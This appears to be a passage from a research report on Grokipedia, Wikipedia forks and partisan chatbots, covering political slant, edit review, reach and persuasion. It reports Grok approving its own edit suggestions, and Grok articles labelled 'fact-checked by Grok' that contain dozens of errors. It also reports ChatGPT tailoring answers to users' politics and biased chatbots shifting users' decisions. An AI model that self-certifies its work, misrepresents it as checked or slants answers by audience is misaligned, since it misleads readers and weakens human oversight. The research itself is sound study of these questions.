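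Both smaller studies used the launch version, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did. By the time Vlahos and colleagues collected their articles on 26 March 2026, the politicians' articles had shrunk from an average of about 15,500 words to 6,500, so the exact figures for sources and copied text may no longer hold.

### How Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum

A newer study uses American politicians to examine whether Grokipedia favours one party or exaggerates both. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026 and of 1,614 that November. They had a program estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They averaged these over each article and calculated

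lean = P(author supports conservatives) − P(author supports liberals)

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

A positive shift means the Grokipedia biography reads as if a more conservative author had written it. One example from the paper is a sentence about Ohio governor Mike DeWine signing a law against abortion. Wikipedia reports the signing without comment, while Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program estimated the probability of a conservative author at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

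In February, 89% of the Republican biographies had shifted to the right, by 0.126 on average. Among the Democratic biographies, 53% had shifted right, and the average shift was 0.001. These averages look like favouritism towards Republicans.

To test that explanation, the researchers used a score called DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress on a left–right scale, roughly from −1 to 1, according to how they voted. It was available for 1,022 politicians. The November shift closely followed a straight line:

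lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

| Ideology score | Calculation | Lean shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6, very liberal | 0.067 − 0.136 | −0.07 |
| −0.4, liberal | 0.067 − 0.091 | −0.02 |
| −0.3, moderately liberal | 0.067 − 0.068 | 0.00 |
| 0.2, moderately conservative | 0.067 + 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 0.5, conservative | 0.067 + 0.114 | 0.18 |

Within each party, the shift to the right grows with a politician's conservatism. Democrats average about zero because the more liberal ones move left and the more moderate ones move right. If Grok simply favoured Republicans, the shift would be about the same for everyone in a party.

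The same result appears when each encyclopedia is considered separately. On Wikipedia, lean rises by 0.210 for each unit of ideology, because even a neutral biography of a conservative describes conservative positions. On Grokipedia, it rises by 0.437, about twice as much. For the liberal at −0.4 and the conservative at 0.5, who are 0.9 units apart, the expected difference in lean between their biographies is 0.9 × 0.210 = 0.19 on Wikipedia and 0.9 × 0.437 = 0.39 on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

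The stretching is uneven, however. The formula moves a politician at the middle of the scale, with a score of 0, to the right by 0.067, and it moves a conservative at 0.5 nearly four times as far as a liberal at −0.5. Grokipedia therefore amplifies ideology and also tilts political biographies to the right. The tilt doesn't extend to biographies in general, since the average shift across 98,013 people of all kinds was 0.002.

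The program's main weakness is that it can't distinguish describing a position from taking it. In the DeWine sentence, for example, "pro-life" is the label that opponents of abortion choose for themselves, but it also accurately reports where DeWine stands. If Grok mentions politicians' views more often than Wikipedia's editors do, the lean would rise with ideology even if Grok never took a side. The ratio between the two slopes remained close to 2 in the third of pairs most similar in length, so longer articles alone don't explain the ratio. People would have to read and label the sentences to determine whether Grok is describing positions or taking them.

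This weakness may also explain why the results seem to conflict with those from the four judges, who rated Grokipedia as less favourable to politicians from socially liberal parties. The program would count a biography that dwells on a politician's left-wing views as a shift to the left, even if the biography is hostile. For example, Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a progressive congresswoman, mentions the backlash she faced for calling Israel a "racist state", which a judge could reasonably find unfavourable. The studies also cover different people, because one used government members from around the world and the other used American politicians.

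Koch and Posztos found no sign that Musk's political spending affected the articles. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC, a campaign group, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. The first group's shift was larger by 0.016, well within the range of chance. The test could miss a modest effect with so few politicians, but it rules out one greater than about 0.07.

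A community-tuned model could exaggerate the point of view of the group it was tuned for. A model asked to describe each side in terms its supporters would accept might push the sides further apart. This is an inference from one company's encyclopedia, and Koch and Posztos did not test whether other models write biographies the same way.

### How Grok judges corrections

A reader who finds a mistake on Grokipedia can highlight the passage and submit a correction through a form. Grok is then supposed to review it. A public log on each article shows whether a suggestion is in review, approved, rejected or implemented. Readers cannot edit articles directly, and there is no talk page where they can argue with each other.

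In the first months, the median wait for a decision on a suggested edit was about three minutes. An analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found that Grok had become the main source of suggestions as well as the judge of them (CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, 2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite the same analysis and date the change to around January 2026. In their own sample of 225,496 suggestions, 57.8% came from Grok's automated accounts.

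When Grok approves its own suggestion, it can overlook the same problems it overlooked when making it, which is an extreme form of the problem of like-minded editors. Neither analysis measured whether articles got better or worse as Grok took over.

Grokipedia had few human contributors, and thirteen of them made 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 in total. More than half of contributors made only one suggestion, while the most active person submitted over 8,000 corrections. Unlike the small groups that run many wikis, these contributors cannot appoint administrators, write rules or overrule the model.

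The log was unreliable. DiResta and Robertson found signs that xAI had rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March 2026. Suggestions were attached to highlighted passages, so when the text changed, the system could no longer match them to it and marked many approved suggestions as rejected. The Tow Center had recorded ten approved changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared as rejected, though their content seemed to be in the article.

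### The halt and the restart

Grok stopped approving or rejecting suggested edits around 24 April 2026. It approved 12 changes to the article on ChatGPT that day, and every later suggestion for the page stayed in review. DiResta and Robertson noticed the backlog and at first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a simple fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June. That suggestion stayed in review too.

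They then checked 34,519 pages that had at least one suggestion and found no decision from the previous three months. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April to see whether xAI was still changing articles outside the queue, and found no changes to the text.

A flood of spam probably didn't cause the halt. Requests to update information made up 97% of suggestions, and Grok had accepted 76.5% of these beforehand. Its automated accounts had also stopped submitting changes, in stages between March and mid-April, before readers' suggestions got stuck. That looks more like xAI winding the system down than a sudden fault, but the company gave no public explanation.

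Infogalactic fell behind because it had too few volunteers. Grokipedia was receiving about 216 corrections a week but still fell behind, because xAI had left no one to approve them. An encyclopedia written by a model depends on its owner to keep running the model.

Grokipedia started updating again in late September. On 30 September, Монахова reported for a Russian business site that Grok had checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk (*Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*). The blogger Camestros Felapton looked at Grokipedia the next day and found that it now described Andy Burnham as Britain's prime minister instead of mayor of Greater Manchester, and recorded deaths that had occurred since April (*Slopopedia lurches back*, 2026). He found that less prominent pages still had many errors.

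The restart was therefore real but patchy at first. It is less clear whether Grok has resumed judging readers' suggestions or is only making its own updates. Koch and Posztos collected their second set of articles on 8 November and still describe that review as halted since April, but their source is DiResta and Robertson's August report.

Their measurements suggest that neither the March rewrite nor the restart changed the political pattern. For the politicians they had already examined, the average shift in November was 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats, almost the same as in February.

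### Errors and strengths a year after launch

Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's two articles about himself. In one, Grok merged him with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. According to that article, he played in the minor leagues, managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later won a Pulitzer Prize for journalism.

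The other article is about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as an award from Manhattan College. The article also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Wikipedia's article is 700 words long, and Adair found no errors in it. Both Grokipedia articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok".

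Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, noticed similar problems in the launch version. He found the style wordy and repetitive, and traced several inaccuracies to Grok's uncritical use of bad sources. Two people checking a few pages can't establish an error rate for millions of articles. Biographies of moderately well-known people may also be especially prone to error, because fewer good sources exist and names are easier to confuse. But these checks reveal factual errors that comparisons of slant can't, since an article can describe a politician neutrally and still attribute another man's career to him.

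Adair also sees strengths in Grokipedia. He thinks Wikipedia's article about him makes too much of trivial events, neglects more important ones and contains no criticism of his work. He writes that Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites and can add context and balance that Wikipedia's articles lack. He would like Wikipedia's overworked editors to learn from this as they debate how to use AI. DiResta and Robertson call many of Grokipedia's articles well structured and thorough, and think a machine-written encyclopedia could work well if people helped edit it.

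A community with its own model could try this arrangement, with the model drafting articles and members correcting them. It would need fewer writers than Conservapedia or Citizendium did, but it would still need people who could catch errors such as confusing two people named Bill Adair.

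## How many people forks and tuned models reach, and who they are

Grokipedia seems to have more readers than the older English-language alternatives to Wikipedia, but far fewer than Wikipedia itself. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate from Similarweb, a web analytics company, that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Wikipedia averaged just under 128 million visits a day in March 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025), which also uses Similarweb's data. At that rate, Wikipedia gets as many visits in about 75 minutes as Grokipedia got in all of June.

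### Visits to the encyclopedias

Conservapedia and Metapedia rank much lower on Similarweb's list of the world's most popular websites. The table combines ranks for April 2026 from Similarweb (2026) with Grokipedia's rank for June.

| Site | What it is | Global rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia | Non-partisan encyclopedia of American politics | 9,957 |
| Grokipedia | Encyclopedia written by Grok | 11,022 |
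| RationalWiki | Wiki that criticizes pseudoscience and Conservapedia | 131,214 |
| Metapedia | White nationalist rival | 296,035 |
| Conservapedia | American conservative rival | 299,581 |
| Infogalactic | Fork of the English Wikipedia | None shown |

Former Conservapedia contributors founded RationalWiki in 2007, largely to refute Conservapedia, and RationalWiki has been the more popular of the two for years. In 2019, it ranked 10,636th in the United States and Conservapedia ranked 24,448th, according to Know Your Meme.

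Conservapedia has few visitors, but they read it, opening 5.5 pages per visit on average and staying for over two and a half minutes, whereas Infogalactic's visitors open two pages and leave after 35 seconds. Many of Infogalactic's visitors may have clicked on a search result expecting Wikipedia. These figures are Similarweb estimates, which are unreliable for sites this small.

These figures don't measure what the visitors believe. Similarweb lists Infogalactic, Metapedia and RationalWiki as the three sites most similar to Conservapedia, based partly on the search terms that lead people to them. RationalWiki's presence on the list is a good reason not to treat such similarity as shared politics. Some of Conservapedia's readers presumably visit to laugh at it. No one seems to have surveyed the politics of any fork's readers.

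### Counts that the sites publish themselves

Grokipedia's own page-view counts don't fit Similarweb's estimate. By early August 2026, Grokipedia had recorded over 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama and 16 million of the one on Elon Musk. If the site had received 6.7 million visits a month since its launch, it would have had about 60 million visits in total. Visitors would then have had to open the Obama article more than once per visit on average.

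Traffic was higher at launch, but not by enough to explain the gap. SQ Magazine, which repeats Similarweb's data, reports that American visits peaked at 460,000 on 28 October 2025 and later fell to about 35,000 per day. The most likely explanation is that Grokipedia's counter includes automated requests from search engines' crawlers or scripts that load the same page repeatedly. DiResta and Robertson treat Grokipedia's counts as evidence of a significant readership, but the Similarweb estimate is a safer guide to how many people use the site.

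The same caution applies to Conservapedia's own numbers. Its founder, Andrew Schlafly, told Inverse for *How Will Wikipedia Navigate the Trump Era?* that the site had 20 million visits in November 2016. That is three times Grokipedia's estimated traffic in June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Conservapedia's modest rank in 2019. Even if Schlafly was right, Conservapedia's audience was far smaller than that of Wikipedia, whose pages had more than 15 billion views a month at the time.

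### Why most forks stay small

Most people reach an encyclopedia through a search engine, and search engines favour pages that many other sites link to. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) compared the two sites using data from Ahrefs, the search-marketing company he works for.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Links from other sites | 880 million | 1.4 million |
| Links per page | 236 | 2 |
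| Search terms for which it appears in results | 45.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Average position in those results | 12 | 41 |
| Estimated monthly page views from search | 2.1 billion | 1.3 million |

At ten results per page, a search result in 41st place would be on the fifth page, and few people look that far. A site with few readers gains few links, which keeps it on the fifth page. Wikipedia has had 25 years to build up its links, and a fork that copies all of its text gets none of them.

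Publishing an enormous number of pages helped Grokipedia only briefly. Its visibility in Google rose until January 2026 and then dropped quickly, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported that February. It seemed to fall further after Google updated its ranking system in March. Search Engine Roundtable's follow-up, *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility*, describes this pattern as common among sites that publish machine-written text on a large scale.

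Habit also keeps people on Wikipedia. Someone who thinks it is unfair to Republicans still has no reason to look up the population of Peru in an unfamiliar encyclopedia. Supporters consider a fork better only on the subjects where they distrust Wikipedia, and most of what people look up has nothing to do with those subjects. With few readers, a fork gains few new editors and falls further behind.

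Ruwiki advertised widely, but very few Russians searched for it by name. It had billboards, a Moscow Metro train decorated in its branding for six months, a pavilion at a national exhibition centre and a part in an art installation. Victoria reports that in one month in mid-2025, users of the Russian search engine Yandex searched for "Ruwiki" 35,336 times and for "Wikipedia" 5,523,689 times, or 156 times as often. These searches are only a rough measure of a site's audience, since people who land on an article usually searched for its subject.

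### State blocking and built-in placement

An alternative to Wikipedia can become very large if people can't reach Wikipedia. China has blocked the Chinese edition since 2015 and all editions since 2019. Baidu Baike therefore has no foreign competitor for most readers in mainland China. Baidu can also put Baike's entries near the top of its search results. It is hard to tell how much of Baike's success comes from the block and how much from the search engine.

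Blocking Wikipedia helps whichever permitted encyclopedia people already know, which may not be the fork. Qiuwen Baike operates behind China's block, but it competes with Baidu Baike. Ruwiki might benefit more from a block, because its closest state-backed competitor has closed. Victoria thinks the Russian government may eventually block Wikipedia to make Ruwiki succeed.

Companies can get a similar result without a block by adding a product to something people already use. Microsoft includes its chatbot Copilot in Windows, and Meta includes Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 17% said they used Copilot and 14% used Meta AI, but only 6% used Claude, which has no such platform (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026).

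None of the volunteer encyclopedias had a large platform behind it, while xAI put Grok inside X and Trump's media company put its search assistant inside Truth Social. For predicting reach, this is the most important difference between the two cases. A user who sees a doubtful post on X can tag Grok in a reply and usually get an answer within seconds. FCAS counted 44 million posts that tagged Grok, from 5.8 million accounts, in the first months after X introduced the feature in March 2025.

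### People who meet a fork's content elsewhere

Fewer people now need to visit an encyclopedia to read what it contains. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. In the same Pew survey, six in ten American adults said they read such summaries (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington paper's estimate that AI Overviews reduced the visits search engines send to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Wikipedia's daily visits had already fallen by 23% between March 2022 and March 2025, so the summaries are probably only part of the reason for the decline.

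Grokipedia does better with this indirect audience than with direct visitors. In a large collection of answers from chatbots and AI search tools, Law found about 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Grokipedia had 1.4% as many citations as Wikipedia, but only 0.06% as much search traffic. Most of its citations came from ChatGPT and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. It did worse in AI Overviews, which rely more on the ordinary search ranking.

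A citation in Law's data is a link that a model gave in answer to a prompt Ahrefs had collected. It doesn't show how many people asked that question, read the answer or opened the link. Many of the cited articles must have little or no political slant. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles and found an average similarity of 0.79 between Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's versions, compared with about 0.62 for articles on unrelated subjects. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia on a power station may therefore be repeating Wikipedia's sentences.

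The citations may also have become rarer since Law published his count in March 2026. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Grokipedia became less visible in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT after it dropped in Google. Chatbots that search the web depend heavily on search rankings, so a fork that ranks badly will probably struggle to reach their users too.

Forks can also reach people through the training data of language models, which doesn't depend on rankings. Conservapedia has few readers, but it was among the sources used to train the language model OLMo 2. Nobody has measured how much such a source affects the answers users see. One website is a very small part of the training data, so its effect is probably slight unless the developer gives it extra weight.

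### Downloads of modified models

Nobody counts the users of an open-weight model, because people run their copies on their own machines. The nearest substitute is the number of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 2.2 billion downloads.

Modified models are popular as a group. Models published by individual users and online communities, rather than companies or universities, made up more than half of the downloads of models created in the last year of the data. But most of these downloads have nothing to do with politics. The most-downloaded publisher, lmstudio-community (16.4% of downloads), repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers. Other popular publishers adapt image generators to particular artistic styles.

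A typical small model has almost no audience. Hugging Face hosted about 1.88 million models, and over a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each. A political group that publishes a tuned model without promoting it should expect similarly few downloads. Longpre and colleagues don't identify politically tuned models, so their data can't show whether any have had more.

Downloads can also greatly overstate or understate a model's use. Programmers' tools often download a model automatically to check that software works. One popular tool does this with OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone now uses for anything else. To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses they ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Downloads understate use when one person puts a downloaded model on a public website, where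 thousands of people may talk to it.

Copies make counting even harder. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models that people had republished on Hugging Face without the original safeguards, along with 8,164 repackaged copies.

### Users of partisan and mainstream chatbots

Surveys measure chatbot use better than downloads do, but they mainly cover the big brands. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The table shows their answers alongside those from Pew, which asked in February which chatbots people ever use.

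| Chatbot | Ever use it (Pew) | Used it in the past week (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Character.AI | 3% | 1% |
| Perplexity | Not listed | 2% |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | 1% |
| Any other service | Not listed | 2% |

The last row gives a rough upper limit for partisan chatbots other than Grok. All the services that Ipsos didn't name had 2% between them, and those services must include many apps for coding, writing and companionship. People might have forgotten to mention an assistant built into a site like Truth Social, but Arya, Enoch and the rest are still very unlikely to have had more than a few million weekly users in the United States. The true number is probably far lower. There seem to be no independent usage figures for any of them.

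The best evidence about a single partisan chatbot concerns Gab's account on X, which began answering users on 12 July 2025. Within a few weeks, people had tagged it in over 92,000 posts and it had replied to 62% of them, more than 56,000 in all. FCAS reports that the posts received over 9 million impressions, the number of times X showed them on someone's screen. That is about 160 for each reply, and one person scrolling past several replies would count several times. (FCAS also credits posts mentioning Grok with 45 trillion impressions. This must be an error, because it would mean a million for every post.)

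Gab's audience on X was therefore small, but it probably included people who would never have visited Gab. Anyone reading a thread could see the bot's reply, even if they hadn't asked for it and didn't know who ran the account.

Grok is much larger than the other chatbots with a political reputation, though its size depends on the measure. It had about 3% of web traffic to the major chatbots in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. Fortune (2026) reports a 15.2% share of the market for chatbot apps, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Neither figure would normally include people who tag Grok in posts on X.

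Even at the lower share of three per cent, far more people ask Grok a question than read Grokipedia, the encyclopedia it wrote. Generative AI websites had 9.5 billion visits a month between June 2025 and May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Three per cent of that would be about 285 million visits a month, some 40 times Grokipedia's estimated traffic. The two sources may not count exactly the same sites, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

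### Whether people choose chatbots by their politics

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views. Researchers study it by asking people which sources they use, by comparing records of use with people's politics, or by offering people a choice of sources in an experiment. Each method can mislead, because people misremember what they read, records don't show why somebody chose a source, and an experiment may offer a choice that nobody faces in daily life.

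Surveys show little sorting of chatbot users by party so far. In a Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, but they don't break down the use of individual chatbots by party. EMI Research Solutions, a market-research firm, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in its own panel had recently used ChatGPT, and that the chatbots' order of popularity was the same in every political group. Such panels are less representative than Pew's, so the five-point difference may not be real. But there is no sign that Republicans have abandoned ChatGPT over its supposed liberal bias.

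In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5% of Republicans, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The politics of using AI* (2026). The gap disappears after adjustment for education, industry and occupation, so it seems to reflect the jobs people have. In a survey that recorded only party, it could easily look like a political preference.

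Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies are diverging faster than their use of AI. Axios (2026) reports that the gap between the parties' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their view of AI had become more positive over the past year. If people start leaving mainstream chatbots for political reasons, conservatives won't necessarily leave first.

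The evidence of sorting is clearer on X, where people can tag either Grok or Perplexity under the same post. *Fact-check?* (2026) summarizes a study by Renault and colleagues, who counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Both bots were equally easy to reach, so convenience can't easily explain the difference. Familiarity might, since Grok belongs to X and its owner promotes it there. Another study cited in the paper found that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences.

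He, Horne and Nevo (2026) report the most direct experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They asked 293 American adults to check eight political headlines with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, whichever they preferred. They built both bots from GPT-5.1, using system prompts and restricted retrieval. Participants saw no political labels, only examples of the outlets each bot would search, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

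| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Most people chose the bot closer to their own politics, but more than a third of conservatives didn't. Some may distrust Breitbart and Newsmax, which were both on the right-leaning bot's source list, or may have wanted to see what the other side's sources reported. The conservatives who chose the right-leaning bot got somewhat less accurate help. It correctly labelled 80–86% of true headlines across the paper's two studies, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot. Both bots had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so a partisan chatbot without those instructions might do worse.

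The experiment probably exaggerates how much people would sort themselves in practice, because it had no neutral option. Outside the laboratory, a conservative can use ChatGPT, which nearly everyone has heard of and which also helps with homework and recipes. The history of the encyclopedias suggests that most people will stay with the general-purpose product, even if they would choose a partisan one when the only choices are partisan.

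The number of people who ask chatbots about politics is also fairly small. Only 13% of American adults get news from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll by Change Research in which 15% of voters said they were likely to use chatbots for political information before the November elections. That included 17% of people planning to vote Republican and 15% of those planning to vote Democratic, but only 9% of the undecided. A partisan chatbot would therefore have trouble reaching undecided voters, who are the easiest to win over, at least through questions about candidates.

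### Sorting inside a single chatbot

People can also sort themselves by the questions they ask, without changing chatbots. Sharma, Liao and Xiao tested this in two controlled experiments for *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). Participants who searched by talking to a language model asked more questions that invited agreement with their existing views than those who used ordinary web search, and as a result saw more one-sided information.

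A model with opinions made the one-sidedness worse if it shared the user's view. A model that argued against the user did little to reduce it, and neither did adding references to the answers. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can broaden someone's reading just by citing good sources. But the experiments used models that are now more than two years old, and newer ones may handle loaded questions differently.

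A mainstream chatbot may do some of the sorting itself if it remembers what a user has told it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with invented users. The researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers changed to suit the politics the statements implied, and some recommended going to church. With no statements at all, ChatGPT's answers were closest to those it gave the left-leaning users.

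ChatGPT can tailor its answers to anyone who mentions voting for Trump, much as Infogalactic planned to tailor its articles. Users of a partisan chatbot usually know its reputation, but ChatGPT's users may not realize that someone else would get a different answer.

Suggesting church to a religious conservative who feels lonely is sensible, and most people would want a friend to do the same. It would be more worrying if ChatGPT told conservatives and liberals different things about whether the climate is warming. The study's eight questions are too few to establish how often personalization affects facts as well as advice.

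ChatGPT's potential audience for politically slanted answers is much larger than any fork's. It has more than five times as many American users as Grok, so adjusting its answers even slightly to each user's politics could expose more people to slanted answers than all the partisan chatbots together. This is an inference from tests on invented users who stated their politics plainly. Real users may reveal much less, or do so only after months of conversation, and only OpenAI has the records to find out.

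## Whether forks and partisan chatbots radicalize their users

Suppose a survey found that people who use Enoch, the chatbot from the owner of Natural News, oppose vaccines far more than people who use ChatGPT. This could have at least three explanations. Opponents of vaccines may have chosen Enoch because its answers match their views, which is called audience sorting. Enoch may have persuaded people who were unsure. Or its users may have talked each other into stronger views on forums, with little influence from the chatbot.

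Each explanation needs different evidence. To show audience sorting, researchers have to know what people believed before they first used the source. To show persuasion, they have to randomly assign people to use the source or not, so that the two groups start out alike on average. To show that discussion within a group shifted its members' views, they have to measure those views before and after the discussion, and compare the members with people who read the same material alone. A single survey of an audience can't distinguish among the three explanations, however extreme the audience is.

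### Metapedia and Conservapedia

No study seems to have measured how an encyclopedia fork or rival changes its readers' views. Researchers have mostly studied what the sites publish. *On Altpedias* uses network diagrams and language-analysis software to map the worldviews of Metapedia, Infogalactic and Rightpedia, another far-right wiki. It argues that these sites present a partisan view as a universal standard, partly by adopting an encyclopedia's tone and format, rather than simply disregarding truth. This presentation might make their claims more convincing to a newcomer, but an analysis of the text can't show whether it does.

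Metapedia's founders wanted to influence people outside their movement. They drew on "metapolitics", an idea popular on the European far right, which holds that activists must change a society's culture and language before they can win political power. An encyclopedia with entries on art and history suits that plan. But Metapedia's small audience limits how many outsiders it could have persuaded. It may matter more to people already in the movement, by giving them a shared vocabulary and version of history.

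Conservapedia shows how a project can become more extreme without radicalizing anyone. The contributors who left to found RationalWiki were among its more critical ones, and administrators had blocked several of them. If five editors' views score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale of conservatism, their average is 6. If the two most moderate editors quit, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. Wikipedia's articles on American politics became more moderate mostly because of a similar change in who edited them.

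The Conservative Bible Project is more suggestive of a group moving itself. Conservapedia's founder, Andrew Schlafly, started it in 2009 to produce an English Bible free of what he saw as liberal bias. Its guidelines called for "powerful conservative terms" and for bringing out the free-market meaning of Jesus's parables. They also called for leaving out passages that the project considered later liberal additions, such as the story in which Jesus saves an adulterous woman from stoning. (Most scholars also think that this story is a later addition, but because it is missing from the earliest manuscripts.)

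Some conservative Christians, including the writer Rod Dreher, ridiculed Conservapedia's project to edit the Bible to fit its politics. The site had set out to defend their beliefs, and editing their scripture was much more extreme than objecting to "CE" in a pupil's homework. But the project, like the site's hostility to relativity, was Schlafly's idea. It may only show what he already thought, on a site where few people were left to talk him out of it. Nobody recorded what the contributors believed before they joined.

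### Group polarization

The usual theory of how a like-minded group shifts its own views is group polarization, which holds that after people discuss an issue, they tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. One reason is that most of the arguments they hear favour the majority's side. People also become more confident when others agree with them, and may want to look at least as committed as the rest of the group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has done the most to popularize the theory, calls discussion groups of like-minded people "a breeding ground for extreme movements" (Sunstein, 2009).

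The best-known political test took place in Colorado in the summer of 2005. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe how 63 people from two cities discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from mostly liberal Boulder talked only with each other, as did those from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They met in ten groups, most with six people, according to Sunstein (2007). Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

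*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), by the same researchers, reports that participants' anonymous opinions also became more extreme, and more alike within each side. This suggests that people were not just going along with the group in public. But the experiment had only 63 participants in ten groups, and members of a group influence each other, so it is closer to ten independent observations than to 63.

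A much larger body of evidence shows no such effect under other conditions. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 21 Deliberative Polls, events where organizers invite a random sample of the public and provide balanced briefing material and moderators. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs, the groups did not routinely polarize and, if anything, became slightly more moderate.

These results are compatible, because the Colorado groups were like-minded by design and the polls' groups were mixed. Whether discussion makes people extreme depends largely on who takes part and under what rules. That fits the finding that politically mixed teams write better Wikipedia articles. A partisan fork has a one-sided membership and its founder's rules, so its few dozen regular editors are more like the people from Colorado Springs than those in a Deliberative Poll. The theory is much less informative about a reader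 who looks up one article and leaves.

It also doesn't apply directly to someone who talks to a chatbot alone, but a chatbot can act like one more person who agrees. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined replies that people wrote with ChatGPT's help in online political discussions. The replies tended to match the post they answered, reinforcing the shared position when both people were on the same side and softening the writer's position when they weren't. Reinforcement was the larger effect overall. This is evidence about what people posted, which may differ from what they believed.

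### What a single conversation can do

Researchers can give a chatbot any outlook and assign people to it at random, which is harder to do with an encyclopedia. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, without knowing that it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made their final decision.

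Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot and Democrats who used the liberal one also shifted all four items towards their own side's priorities, compared with people who used the neutral chatbot.

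In the second task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The conservative chatbot had no detectable effect on Republicans' support for conservative ideas, probably because they already supported them. People who noticed the bias were no less influenced by it. Fisher and colleagues measured these changes straight after the conversations. The budget was also made up, so participants may have been persuaded more easily than they would have been on a question they cared about.

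In a 2025 Nature study, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on a question people care about, how to vote. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the main results. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Opposition voters shifted by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants).

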